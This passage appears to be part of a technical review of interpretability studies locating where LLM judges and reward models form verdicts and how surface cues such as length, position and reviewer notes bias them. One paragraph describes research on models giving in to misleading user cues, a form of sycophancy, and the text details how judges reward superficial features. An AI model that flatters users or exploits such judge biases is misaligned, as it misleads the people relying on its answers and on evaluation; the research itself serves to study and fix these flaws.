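The correctness pair suggests that the layers with the largest effects vary a good deal. Its three largest effects came from attention blocks in layers 9 to 14, and the first two layers don't appear at all. However, the mean gap on correctness is only 4.5, so these effects are also about three times as large as a typical preference. The objection to the early result therefore applies here too, and the two results don't establish that Skywork judges helpfulness early and correctness in the middle of the network.

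### A similar result for gendered phrasing

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) report large effects in early layers across more than a thousand pairs of requests. They took real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one twice. One version used features that linguists associate with women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", and the other was more direct. Several models wrote simpler and less formal documents in response to the first version.

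To find out where this happens, Van Koevering and Field examined Llama-3.2-3B, a 28-layer model. They replaced one layer's activations for the hedged request with those for the direct one, and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence averaged 6.57 at layer 0 and stayed between 6.4 and 6.6 up to layer 7. It then fell slowly, to 5.89 at layer 15 and 5.44 at layer 22. They conclude that layers 0 to 7 make the strongest causal contributions.

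The decline from layer 0 to layer 22 is only 17%. With about a thousand pairs, it is probably not due to chance, but swapping the text would also produce a nearly flat curve. If two requests have the same length and a researcher replaces the whole stream at every position, the later layers process the other request, regardless of which layer the swap is made at. The divergence is then the same at every layer.

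Real pairs don't line up word for word. One hedged request for help with a sailing instructor's cover letter has 64 words, while the direct version has 18, so the patch mixes activations from different words. The hedged request also asks the model to bring out her passion for the water, so the two requests differ in content as well as tone.

The divergence of 6.57 is also very large. In nats, the usual unit, it means that one distribution typically gives about 700 times less probability to the tokens that the other favours. That seems too large a difference for two requests for the same letter. KL divergence increases with any change in the predictions, including damage caused by the patch, so it doesn't show whether the patched model moved towards its normal response to the direct request. The researchers don't report the divergence between the two unpatched runs, which would be a useful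 comparison.

They also trained probes to tell the two kinds of request apart. Accuracy was 96% at layer 1, peaked at 98.8% at layer 5 and stayed above 96% through the last layer, so the probes give little reason to single out the early layers. Accuracy was at chance on the token embeddings, but that measurement may contain an error. The average embedding of a request reflects which words it contains, and words like "maybe" should be enough for a probe to distinguish the two kinds.

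Steering gives better evidence that an early layer can influence style. Adding the direction for hedged language at layer 5 made the model's writing more hesitant, though stronger steering reduced the output to repeated words. But the model was writing documents, not judging them, so this result doesn't show where a reward model forms a preference.

### What would make the test informative

The two texts should match token for token except for one cue. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing key words with similar ones of the same token length, which keeps the input natural and the positions aligned. To test bold type, a researcher could replace each double asterisk with a quotation mark, as long as both are single tokens. The reward gap between the two versions would measure how much more the model rewards bold type than quotation marks, and each patching effect would be expressed as a share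 of that gap.

Length is harder to test, because a longer answer necessarily has more tokens. One option is to patch only the last token, which is the same end marker in both answers.

Patching different positions separately also helps. Patching the asterisks in an early layer should have a large effect on any reward model whose score depends on bold type, since this is nearly the same as swapping in the other text. Patching the last token is more informative because it can have an effect only after attention has brought information about the bold type there. A large effect at the last token in layers 0 to 3 would be evidence of early influence, though the vector there might only encode the formatting, which later layers then turn into reward.

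As a baseline, the researcher could repeat each patch with activations from an unrelated answer of the same length, which would show how much of the effect comes simply from disrupting the model. If MLP 0's output from a random answer also lowers the reward by about 30, the original effect has little to do with the preference. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applies the same idea to ablation by comparing each removed direction with random directions in the same layer. In some layers, removing the directions that a probe had found did no more damage than removing random ones. Baselines can also catch errors in the analysis. *Opening LLM Judges* initially found a correlation of about 0.97 between attribution and causal effect in reward models, but a check with random components showed that this was an artefact, and the corrected figure was 0.32.

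Another design keeps the text the same and moves activations between two versions of a model. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) did this with a language model before and after preference training, moving one layer's activations from one version to the other and measuring the change in how strongly the model favoured the preferred answer. A similar swap between the 2024 Skywork reward model and its 8B successor, which have the same underlying network, might show which layers account for the smaller style bonus.

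Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, applied some of these controls to two LLM judges, Themis and Prometheus, which rate summaries of news articles from 1 to 5. GPT-4o added one error to each summary and recorded which tokens it changed. The eight kinds of error included spelling mistakes, wrong tenses, swapped names and altered numbers, with 200 pairs of correct and corrupted summaries for each kind. The researchers then restored activations from the correct summary, either in a window of six tokens starting at the error or only at the last token of the input.

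In layers 0 to 5, restoring an MLP's output at the altered token raised the rating, while restoring it at the next five tokens had almost no effect. This held for both spelling mistakes and factual errors. To detect a swapped name, the model has to compare the summary with the article, but an MLP processes each position separately. So the early effect probably comes from bringing back the right name, which later layers can then compare with the article, rather than from a judgment that the swapped name is wrong.

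At the last token, where the model produces its rating, the early MLPs had very little effect. In Themis, restoring an MLP below layer 15 recovered about 1% of the difference between the two summaries on average, compared with 12.5% for MLPs above that layer. Attention at this position had most of its effect in layers 13 to 15, which seem to bring information about the error to the last token.

Vasava and Jiang kept only pairs in which the error changed the rating, so these figures don't cover errors that had no effect on the judges' ratings. They also excluded style changes because these affect many tokens at once, so their experiment covers spelling and grammar but not Markdown or length.

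## At what depth is the verdict settled?

In the two judges that Vasava and Jiang studied, early MLPs had almost no effect at the last token, where a judge produces its rating. *Opening LLM Judges*, by Sourabrata Mukherjee and Sunayana Sitaram of Microsoft Research, reports a related test on many more models. They collected 64 open-weight graders with 0.36 to 405 billion parameters and intervened on the activations of 41 LLM judges.

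### When a patch first flips the verdict

Suppose a judge reads a question followed by two answers and chooses "A". The researchers run it again with the answers in the opposite order, and a consistent judge now chooses "B". They save the residual stream at one layer of this second run, at the last token before the judge names its choice, and insert it at the same layer and position in the first run. If the verdict changes to "B", the vector at that layer was enough to determine the verdict.

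Mukherjee and Sitaram tested ten depths in each judge, with 8 to 12 pairs of answers, and looked for the shallowest depth at which the patch changed the verdict in more than half the pairs. The median depth was 0.58, where 0 is the first layer and 1 is the last, or about layer 18 in a 32-layer model. In two of the 41 judges, the patch did not change most verdicts at any depth, so the comparison covers the other 39.

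This design avoids the main problems with Nadaf's patching. Both runs contain the same two answers, so the texts are nearly the same length. The patch replaces a single vector, at a position where both texts have the same token.

The result counts against the idea that the verdict is complete after the first few layers, but those layers may still have done much of the comparing at other token positions. For example, a judge could detect bold type in layer 2 and compare the answers' lengths in layer 6, at the tokens that follow the second answer, while attention brings the result to the last token only in layer 18. So 0.58 is the depth by which the last token has enough information to determine the verdict.

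The figure is also approximate, because neighbouring depths on the grid are about three layers apart in a 32-layer model. If a judge picks the first answer whatever the order, both runs end in "A", so no patch between them can flip the verdict. Such pairs make it harder for any depth to reach a majority, which can only push the measured depth later.

Steering showed a more gradual change with depth. Each unit of steering changed the verdict by 0.13 at 20% of depth, 0.47 at 50% and 1.70 at 90%. Early layers therefore have some influence at the last token, but the same amount of steering had about 13 times as much effect at 90% of depth as at 20%.

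When judges scored a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed later still, at 0.9 to 1.0 of the model's depth. This is a little hard to reconcile with Vasava and Jiang's findings. Their judges also rate one text at a time, but the attention blocks bring information about an error to the last token around layer 14 of 32. The two results may not conflict, because Vasava and Jiang's judges were trained specifically to rate, and they measured a partial recovery of the rating, whereas Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for a decision.

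### Changing the verdict before anyone can read it

A language model normally converts only its final vector into probabilities for the next token. A technique called the logit lens applies that conversion at every layer:

p_ℓ = softmax(W · norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the matrix that turns a vector into one score per token. Mukherjee and Sitaram used this lens to find the depth at which its reading first matched the judge's final verdict. The median depth was 0.91, about layer 28 of 32. In 34 of the 39 judges, the patch changed the verdict at an earlier layer than the lens could read it.

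For roughly ten layers, the vector at the last token can determine the verdict even though the lens can't recover it. This is probably because a middle layer can hold the choice in a direction that the output doesn't use, which also limits Nadaf's depth figures for Skywork. *PatchLens* also warns of the opposite error: a token that ranks first at layer 10 may not still rank first at the output.

Vasava and Jiang applied the lens to their two 32-layer judges. The probability of every rating from 1 to 5 was close to zero until about layer 22 and then rose steeply, with the sharpest rise at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. The rise came at the same depth for spelling mistakes as for swapped names and altered numbers, though we might expect the rating to become readable earlier for spelling mistakes if judges handled superficial errors in earlier layers.

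The researchers removed each of the 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, one at a time. In Themis, 30% of the heads with a clear effect were in layers 10 and 11, nearly five times the share expected from an even spread. Errors of spelling, grammar and word order involved somewhat earlier heads than factual errors did. They also involved heads in layers 7 to 9, where factual errors involved few, but not heads in the first four layers.

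Vasava and Jiang also ran Llama-3-8B, the model Themis was trained from, before any training as a judge. It had a similar band of attention around layer 13, and its ratings became readable at layer 28. Training as a judge made the ratings readable two layers earlier. It also reduced the average effect of MLPs below layer 15 at the last token from 0.056 to 0.010, where 1 would mean full recovery of the original rating.

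### How most of the effect escapes attribution

Attribution correlated only weakly with causal effect in the 41 judges (0.31) because it misses effects that pass through later components. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that these indirect effects made up 82% of surface bias's influence on the verdict. Components added the rest directly to the output.

Later MLPs carried an estimated 0.63 of the indirect effect, and later attention blocks carried an estimated 0.39. The two shares come from separate calculations, so they needn't add up to 1.

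Attribution was highest at layer 30, while removing components had the largest effect at layer 18. These locations are approximate because the judges have different numbers of layers, but they are consistent with the gap between where the verdict can be read and where it can be changed. A researcher who relied on attribution would conclude that the last few layers make the decision.

### Heads for position and a direction for length

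The same study tried to find the components responsible for two surface biases. For position bias, Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked attention heads by their effect on the judge's preference for one position, then removed the top few. The bias fell by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% when they removed random heads. Heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others, so their effect wasn't specific to one set of questions. About half of the bias remained, so the researchers say these heads carry it "in part".

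Length bias worked differently. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict length from a judge's residual stream and took the probe's weights as the direction for length. They then removed whatever part of the activations lay along the resulting subspace. For a single direction u of length 1, the operation is

h′ = h − (u·h) u

The edit moved the bias score from 0.41 to −0.11. It overshot, so the judges slightly favoured shorter answers, but the bias was about a quarter of its original size. A comparison with random directions, like the one with random heads, would strengthen this result.

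Removing the length direction reduced the judge's bias toward long answers but did not improve its agreement with people. This is a bit surprising, since a judge that favours long answers less should make fewer mistakes when the long answer is worse. Perhaps the edit also removed useful information, or perhaps the judge had no better basis for choosing without length.

Steering along the bias directions flipped about 67% of verdicts. Directions taken from one judge also shifted another judge's scores, so judges evidently represent these biases in partly similar ways. The paper doesn't give the layers of the position heads or the length direction, so these experiments identify parts of the mechanism but not their depth.

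Position heads may matter less in the largest current models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found more severe position bias in models below 32 billion parameters, and almost none when models wrote a long chain of reasoning before answering. Most of the judges in the intervention experiments were also below 32 billion parameters. However, the study examined multiple-choice options and the placement of information in a text, not verdicts on two answers.

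Long reasoning also complicates the question of depth. A judge uses every layer to produce each token, and the first layer can then draw on that token when the judge produces the next one. If the judge has already written "the second answer is wrong", an early layer at the final token can pick up a conclusion that took many passes through the full network to reach.

### Wrong verdicts and recoverable preferences

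LLMBar, a benchmark from 2024, has an adversarial part in which the answer that looks better is the worse one. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on it. Averaged over both answer orders, the verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, and 72% of the judges scored below 50%. The same judges scored a median of 89% on an easy set, so they could compare answers when appearance and quality didn't conflict.

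Without the averaging, agreement was 48.3%. Correcting for position normally helps a judge, but here position bias had made some verdicts nearly random, which hid part of the preference for longer answers.

The researchers then trained a small probe to predict the human label from each judge's activations, without changing the judges themselves. The probe agreed with the human labels 84.6% of the time.

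The probe might have achieved this just by reading the lengths of the answers, since choosing the shorter one is right 79.9% of the time on this set. To test that, the researchers measured nine surface features of each pair, including length, position, lists, headers and bold type. If x is the judge's activation vector and s is the list of nine features, they fitted a linear regression

x ≈ Bs + a

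and trained the probe on what was left over, x − Bs − a. Its accuracy fell to 68.6%. With shuffled labels it was 50.7%, so a little over half of the probe's lead over chance survived.

A linear regression removes only the linear part of each relationship, so a nonlinear trace of length could remain. The researchers therefore also built a subset of pairs balanced for length, on which a probe scored 68.4% and the judges' verdicts scored 48.2%. Because the two checks agree, length is unlikely to explain everything. The regression could also remove too much, including real information about quality that correlates with length.

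On four benchmarks, removing length alone lowered the probe's accuracy by the same amount as removing all nine features, to within half a percentage point. Removing Markdown, lists, headers and bold type as well made almost no further difference. These results show which features predict the human labels, but a judge could still reward formatting unrelated to those labels.

The comparison between probe and judge somewhat favors the probe, because it was trained on human labels from LLMBar and the judge wasn't. A probe trained on LLMBar did 29 points worse on RewardBench 2 than the judges' own verdicts, so much of what it had learned was specific to LLMBar. A probe fitted on other judges and applied to a new one, without any labels for that judge, beat the new judge's verdicts on LLMBar by only about 8 points.

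Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish between presence, influence, and use. Information is *present* if a probe can predict it from the activations, and *used* if the judge relied on it to reach its verdict. A component has *influence* if changing it changes the verdict. The probe shows that information about human preferences is present, and the patching and ablation experiments show that certain components have influence. Neither shows that a judge used the information the probe found. Being able to change a judge's verdict early also didn't predict a large gain from the probe (the correlation was 0.06).

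For length, the evidence comes closer to showing that the judge uses the information in its activations. Removing a direction from the judge's ordinary activations removed most of its preference for longer answers, as we would expect if the judge relied on that direction. The corresponding test for quality would be to remove the direction the probe uses to predict human labels and check whether the judge gives fewer correct verdicts.

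### When reading the activations helps

Mukherjee and Sitaram defined a surface-confound score to predict where a probe would beat the verdict. The score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the answers' lengths, tested on examples it wasn't trained on. A score of 50% means that length doesn't help predict which answer people prefer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the 50 judges. The "lens probe" uses only the logit lens readings from each layer, and the "full probe" uses a compressed version of the residual stream.

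| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict | Verdict, both orders | Lens probe | Full probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 48.3 | 45.6 | 75.8 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench, easy | 77 | 69.0 | 81.5 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
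| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 64.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 55.5 |

The lens probe's gain over the verdict rose with the surface-confound score (rank correlation 0.90). On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, where length predicts nothing, asking the judge once with the answers in each order and averaging the results worked about as well as a probe or better.

The correlation is less informative than it looks because a probe trained on human labels can learn to read length from the activations, so it will do well wherever length predicts the label. On RewardBench 2, the length classifier beats both probes, and on LLMBar it beats the lens probe. A better test would compare the score with the gain that remains after removing the surface features.

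A similar problem affects the two tasks that the researchers present as a confirmed prediction of no gain. In both, judges scored single answers in Indian languages against a rubric, so there was no second answer to differ in length or position. The probe did no better than the judge's own score, as predicted. But on the 80 human-scored items in each task, both the judges' scores (−0.006 and 0.013) and the probes' (0.017 and −0.053) had almost no correlation with the human scores. The judges may have had no useful information about quality for a probe to recover.

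The probe did help where length was misleading. With 256 human labels, it averaged 68.2% across six judges and four benchmarks, compared with 56.8% for the plain verdict and 61.7% when the judge was told to ignore length and position. The whole gain came from RewardBench 2 and LLMBar. The researchers also fully retrained a 24-billion-parameter judge on 3,349 labels. Its score on held-out pairs fell from 70.0% to 65.9%, while a probe trained on the same labels scored 75.3%. They used default training settings, so this doesn't show that probes generally beat retraining.

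Finally, they trained a small policy by DPO on LLMBar pairs, taking the labels from a judge's verdicts, the probe's choices or humans. The policy preferred the right answer 46.3% of the time with the judge's labels, 78.7% with the probe's and 82.5% with the human ones. The test had only 80 pairs. Always choosing the shorter answer would have produced labels about as good as the probe's, so some of the improvement may have come from teaching the policy to prefer short answers.

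Reward models showed the same gap between output and activations. Readings from a middle layer had a rank correlation with human labels 0.2 to 0.3 higher than the reward's. The researchers used patching to measure the verdict's depth only in LLM judges, so the 0.58 figure may not apply to reward models.

### A shared evaluator with separate outputs

If judging happens in the middle of the network, different judging tasks might share the components that do it. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such shared components in five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The models rated grammar, logical consistency, similarity of meaning, the helpfulness of answers and the positivity of reviews.

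"Format" in the title means the kind of output the prompt asks for, such as a rating from 1 to 5 or a "Yes" or "No", not Markdown. In the paper's example, Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked if they were similar. The two answers would lead to different conclusions about how the model judged the pair, though they aren't flatly contradictory.

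The researchers paired texts that deserve opposite ratings and have the same number of tokens. They defined the model's expected rating as

EV = Σ r · P(r)

where P(r) is the probability of rating r. Then they estimated how much each connection between two components contributes to the difference in EV. Patching every connection would take too long, since Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million of them for the grammar task alone. They used an approximation instead:

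score = (S_clean − S_corrupt) · ∇R

The first factor is the difference in the sending component's output between the two texts. The gradient ∇R estimates how strongly a change at the receiving component would affect EV.

Actual patching largely confirmed the approximation. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 or fewer of the highest-ranked connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating, while restoring random connections recovered almost none.

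Feldhus and colleagues then compared the connections used for ratings with those used for labels on the same texts. The shared part, which they call the "Latent Evaluator", lies mainly in the middle and later layers and is fed by early MLPs that encode the input. Other components, mostly late attention heads, serve only one kind of output and turn the judgment into a number or a word. In a logit lens analysis, the rating and label versions were most alike between about 50% and 85% of depth and diverged at the final layers.

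Because both texts in a pair have the same number of tokens, the shared evaluator can't be just a length detector. Their formatting could still differ, especially in the pairs of chatbot answers, so the experiment doesn't rule out other surface cues.

The researchers left out the early layers that read the input when they calculated how much the tasks overlap, so we can't tell from the overlap scores whether tasks also share early components, though they very likely do. In Gemma-3-12B, the three attention heads that most clearly serve both kinds of output are in the last three of its 48 layers. They mainly forward a signal to the position of the rating, so they seem closer to the end of the judgment than to where it forms.

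Removing the evaluator destroyed the models' ability to judge, but in four of the five models it generally damaged factual knowledge less than removing an equal number of random components did. Feldhus and colleagues take this as evidence that the evaluator is specialised for judging. But random components can include the first MLPs, and damaging them disrupts nearly everything a model does. In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on clinical questions after random removals averaged 63%, with a standard deviation of 31 points over only three trials. If one trial removed part of an indispensable early layer, that could explain the large spread. Removing random components from the same depth as the evaluator would be a fairer comparison.

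Steering provides better evidence that tasks share a judgment signal. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between highly and poorly rated texts on one task, then added it to the activations on another. In Qwen2.5-7B, a direction from grammar raised the average rating for logical consistency from 2.75 to 4.94. In Gemma-3-12B, the real direction raised a baseline rating of 3.44 to 4.61, while all ten sets of random directions of the same size lowered it to between 1.80 and 2.21. Random disturbance lowered scores here too, which supports the suspicion that Nadaf's very large early effects came partly from damage to the model.

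To test the claim about separate outputs, Feldhus and colleagues saved the evaluator's activations from a prompt where the model gave a high rating and inserted them into a yes-or-no prompt about a bad text. In Qwen2.5-7B, at least 99% of the verdicts became positive on four of the five tasks, but in most of the other models few did. In Gemma-3-27B, 97% of the verdicts changed on the similarity task, but at most 5% changed on any other task.

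They attribute the failures to late branches that don't pass on the judgment. They acknowledge that the evaluator's activations might instead differ between ratings and labels in those cases, which would mean that the evaluator isn't fully shared. The steering results favour their explanation, but the evidence for fragile output branches is much stronger in Qwen2.5-7B than in the other models.

### Swapping layers between a base model and its tuned version

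*Alignment is Localized*, by Archie Chaudhury, asks which layers change a model's preferences during training. The study compares Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version. Both have 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15. Chaudhury gave them the same 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and measured how strongly each model favoured the preferred one:

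Δ = log p(preferred | prompt) − log p(rejected | prompt)

Chaudhury then replaced one layer's activations in the base model with those from the tuned model and recorded the change in Δ. The increase was largest in the middle layers, around layer 8, and small in the early and late layers. Moving activations from the base model into the tuned one had little effect. Random noise also had little effect.

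The small effect in the late layers is odd. If the swap replaces the entire residual stream, as the description suggests, then after layer 15 the base model has the tuned model's final vectors and should give nearly the same probabilities, so the effect there should equal nearly the whole difference between the two models. A much larger effect at layer 8 would mean that a hybrid, with tuned layers below and base layers above, favours the preferred answers far more than the tuned model does. That could reflect an abnormal computation rather than a place where training stored people's preferences.

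Other details weaken the conclusion. A regression meant to identify the important layers gave a non-zero coefficient only to layer 8. Chaudhury presents this as confirmation, but the coefficient is −0.18, so a larger difference between the models at layer 8 went with a smaller effect. The paper also reports that four components of the activations are enough to reproduce the full effect, but it gives their share of the variance as about 15% in the text and 98.6% in the table.

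Even without these problems, the study would be indirect evidence about judging. It measures how likely a model is to write each answer, and a model that seldom writes bad answers needn't use the same layers as a judge comparing answers. Instruction tuning also changes much more than preferences.

### How far the studies agree

The table puts the main results on the same scale, where 0 is the first layer and 1 is the last.

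| Study | What happens there | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and Sitaram | A patch at the last token first flips the verdict | 0.58 |
| Mukherjee and Sitaram | The lens can read the verdict | 0.91 |
| Vasava and Jiang | The lens can read the rating | 0.81 and 0.84 |
| Feldhus and colleagues | Ratings and labels have the most similar representations | 0.50–0.85 |
| *Alignment is Localized* | Swapping in a tuned layer has the largest effect | 0.53 |

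Mukherjee and Sitaram, Feldhus and colleagues, and Chaudhury all find the most important activity in the middle of the network or later. The first two papers also find that the judgment exists before the output stage, that MLPs carry much of it, and that the final output can fail to reflect it. Their methods and most of their tasks differ, so their agreement gives these findings some support. Chaudhury's result is consistent with theirs but adds little, because it has problems and doesn't test a judge.

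None of the three gives good evidence that a verdict is complete in layers 0 to 3. They show less about what those layers contribute, because Mukherjee and Sitaram patched only the last token and Feldhus and colleagues left early layers out of their overlap scores. Both results are compatible with early layers detecting a surface cue and passing it to later layers.

A verdict that forms in the middle of the network can still rest on surface cues. On LLMBar, judges whose decisions typically form past the halfway point chose the worse answer more often than the better one.

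## What becomes of surface cues in the deeper layers?

A model can detect a surface cue within a few layers, but its judgment usually forms around the middle of the network or later. In between, the cue could stay a separate signal or become part of the model's estimate of quality.

Suppose a judge would give an answer 7 points but takes off 2 because a note says that most reviewers disliked it. If a layer stores the quality estimate in one direction and the bad reviews in another, an engineer can delete the reviews and leave the estimate intact. If the layer stores only the result, 5, its activations look the same as for an answer that deserves a 5, and no edit at that layer can restore the missing points without also raising the answers that deserve a 5. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a later layer can also write the lowered estimate while a trace of the note remains.

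### One answer with fourteen small changes

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, traced seven surface cues through LLM judges. They took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and collected an answer to each from one of six language models. For each cue, they then made a favourable and an unfavourable version of every answer. For example, all fourteen versions of one answer keep its conclusion that a man lying on moss and looking up at trees must be in a forest.

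Seven judges scored every version from 1 to 10 without writing out any reasoning. The table shows the average change in score for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave the plain answers 5.84 on average.

| Cue | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | "GPT-4:" before the answer | +0.01 | "GPT-2:" before the answer | −0.38 |
| Length | A few extra phrases | +0.16 | Shorter wording | −0.60 |
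| Reviewers | A note such as "92% of reviewers found this helpful" | −0.46 | A note that most reviewers disliked it | −1.56 |
| Citations | A plausible reference | +0.02 | "[citation needed]" markers | −0.79 |
| Tone | Scholarly wording | +0.17 | Emotional wording | −0.07 |
| Revision | A note about careful revision | +0.77 | A note that nobody reviewed this AI output | −0.57 |
| Author | A note naming a well-regarded group | −0.19 | A note naming an extremist | −0.94 |

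Unfavourable cues caused most of the distortion in this judge's scores, as they did for the other six judges. Even a note of praise from reviewers lowered the score. Perhaps the judge treats such a note as an attempt to influence it, but then it is odd that the note about careful revision raised the score so much.

Some of these penalties may be reasonable. A person who sees a single answer and a report that most reviewers disliked it might mark it down too. To rule this out, Xu and colleagues asked graduate students to compare cued and plain versions, and the students rated them as practically equal. But the students saw both versions together, so they could tell the answer was the same, while the judge saw only one. The judging prompts in the paper's appendix also have no place for the question, although the method section describes a prompt that includes it. A judge that sees an answer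 without its question has little else to judge it by, so the reviewers' opinion is some evidence of the answer's quality.

### From a pair of answers to a bias direction

For each pair, Xu and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token before the score and subtracted one version from the other at every layer ℓ:

Δh_ℓ = h_ℓ(cued) − h_ℓ(plain)

The researchers estimated the bias direction by averaging these differences over many pairs and rescaling the result to length 1. They also tried a median, which is less sensitive to outliers, and the direction in which the differences vary most. They got three other estimates from classifiers that separate cued inputs from plain ones.

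At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, estimates of the same kind had cosine similarities of at least 0.91, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Similarity between the two kinds was only 0.55 to 0.65. A single direction is also a simplification, because the main axis of the differences at this layer accounts for 39–47% of their variance, depending on the cue, and it takes five axes to reach 83–89%.

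Xu and colleagues fitted the directions only on pairs whose scores differed by at least two points in the expected way. They argue that if a cue doesn't change the score, there is no error to explain. But this means the two versions in every pair differ clearly in score as well as in whether they contain the cue, so the fitted direction combines the trace of the cue with whatever represents the changed score.

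### How the signal changes with depth

The next table compares inputs with unfavourable cues to plain inputs across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The second column gives the share of cued inputs that lie farther from the centre of the plain inputs than 90% of the plain inputs do. The third shows how well the best single axis separates cued inputs from plain ones. The last gives a classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random cued input above a random plain one; guessing gives 0.5.

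| Layer | Far from plain inputs | Separability | Classifier AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 48% | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 15 | 62% | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 73% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 25 | 81% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 31 | 87% | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The classifier can already detect the cue easily by layer 5. It does best at layers 10 to 15 and then gets slightly worse, while the cued inputs keep moving away from the plain ones. Xu and colleagues think this happens because simple traces of the wording give way to a cleaner bias direction. Different cues also move apart with depth. In two-dimensional maps of the differences, the note about careful revision and the note about an extremist overlap at layer 5 but form distinct groups at layer 25.

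Part of the growth probably occurs because attention takes several layers to bring information about the cue to the last token. When the researchers later built a failure predictor, they discarded features that hardly varied, most of which came from layers 1 to 4. The table may therefore show information arriving at the last token as well as the model transforming it. The classifier also does best close to the layers where attention had most of its effect at the last token in Vasava and Jiang's judges. Xu and colleagues found a similar but noisier pattern when they averaged over all tokens, which suggests that arrival doesn't explain all of the growth.

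Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid one of these problems in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. Their models answered multiple-choice questions rather than judging answers, and the prompts contained misleading cues, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. The researchers compared prompts on which the model followed the cue with prompts on which it did not. Both groups contain the cue, so the difference between them can't simply reflect its presence. In five model families, this signal was strongest at 0.55 to 0.74 of the network's depth, or about layers 18 to 23 of 32.

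A patch first flipped a judge's verdict at a median depth of 0.58, which is consistent with that range. The signal could still partly reflect the model's confidence in its answer, since a model probably gives in more often on questions that are hard for it.

### Steering the score down and up

To test whether a bias direction v affects the score, Xu and colleagues added it to the activations at one layer while the judge read a plain answer:

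h′ = h + αv

They looked for the steering strength α that moved the scores most while keeping at least 93% of the outputs valid and worsening the ranking of the answers no more than the written cue did. The table gives the resulting shift in Llama-3.1-8B's scores, in points. Steering raised the scores for the revision note and lowered them for the other cues.

| Cue | Written into the answer | Steering | Random direction |
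|---|---|---|---|
| Most reviewers disliked it | 1.66 | 3.43 | 0.31 |
| Extremist author | 1.45 | 2.65 | 0.28 |
| Missing citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.21 |
| Shorter wording | 0.61 | 1.46 | 0.19 |
| Unreviewed AI output | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.18 |
| Careful revision | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.14 |

Random directions of the same size moved the scores 6 to 11 times less, so the effect isn't just damage from a large disturbance. According to the abstract, random directions are an order of magnitude weaker, but the gap reaches tenfold for only one cue in the table. The 0.38 for the careful revision note also conflicts with the average rise of 0.77 reported for it elsewhere in the paper.

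The largest steering effects are the least informative about how a judge weighs a cue. Steering had its strongest effect at layer 31, the last layer, for five of the six cues, and at layer 30 for missing citations. Steering at the last layer can change the number the judge is about to write, but it can't change how the judge evaluates the answer. Because the researchers chose pairs with different scores, the steering direction at layer 31 must include the difference between writing, say, a 7 and a 5.

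The results from earlier layers are more convincing. For the note about dissatisfied reviewers, steering at layer 15 moved the scores by 1.74 points, almost exactly as much as the note itself did. Steering at layer 7 with another estimate of the direction moved them by 1.33. Xu and colleagues say their chosen layers range from 15 to 31, which is true of 16 of the 18 combinations of cue and method in their results. The other two use layer 7. Xu and colleagues also tried layers 1 and 4, but neither worked best for any combination.

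Subtracting the direction from answers with a real cue also worked, but only partly. It closed 61% of the gap between cued and plain scores for the reviewers' note, 62% for missing citations and 52% for unreviewed AI output. When the researchers fitted the direction on some pairs and tested it on others, the figures fell to 51%, 54% and 45%. About half of the gap remained, although the abstract describes the result as "restoring baseline scoring".

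Xu and colleagues conclude from steering that the direction is sufficient to move the scores, but they don't claim that the judge normally uses it when it reads a cue. To test whether it does, they suggest patching specific paths through the network. In the example of the reviewers' note, that would mean restoring the plain answer's activations at chosen places along those paths and checking where this brings back the lost points.

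### Predicting which scores will fall

Xu and colleagues also used the bias directions to predict errors. They measured how far each answer's activations lay along the directions at every layer, then trained a simple classifier to predict whether the cue would lower the answer's score by at least one point. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.82 on three held-out benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini, which estimated the same risk from the answer's text, reached about 0.63.

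This comparison favours the activations because the classifier was trained on this judge's errors, while GPT-4o-mini had no training examples. A text classifier with the same training might do much better, since the type of cue alone helps predict the judge's errors. A bad report from reviewers lowers the score by 1.56 points on average, while emotional wording lowers it by only 0.07. The held-out benchmarks contained the same seven cues, so the test covers new questions but not new kinds of bias.

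Activations can also reveal sensitivity to answer order. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), linear probes on four judges' activations predicted, before each verdict, whether swapping the answers would change it. The paper notes that this is evidence of a predictive signal, not of a cause.

### Separate directions with a shared effect

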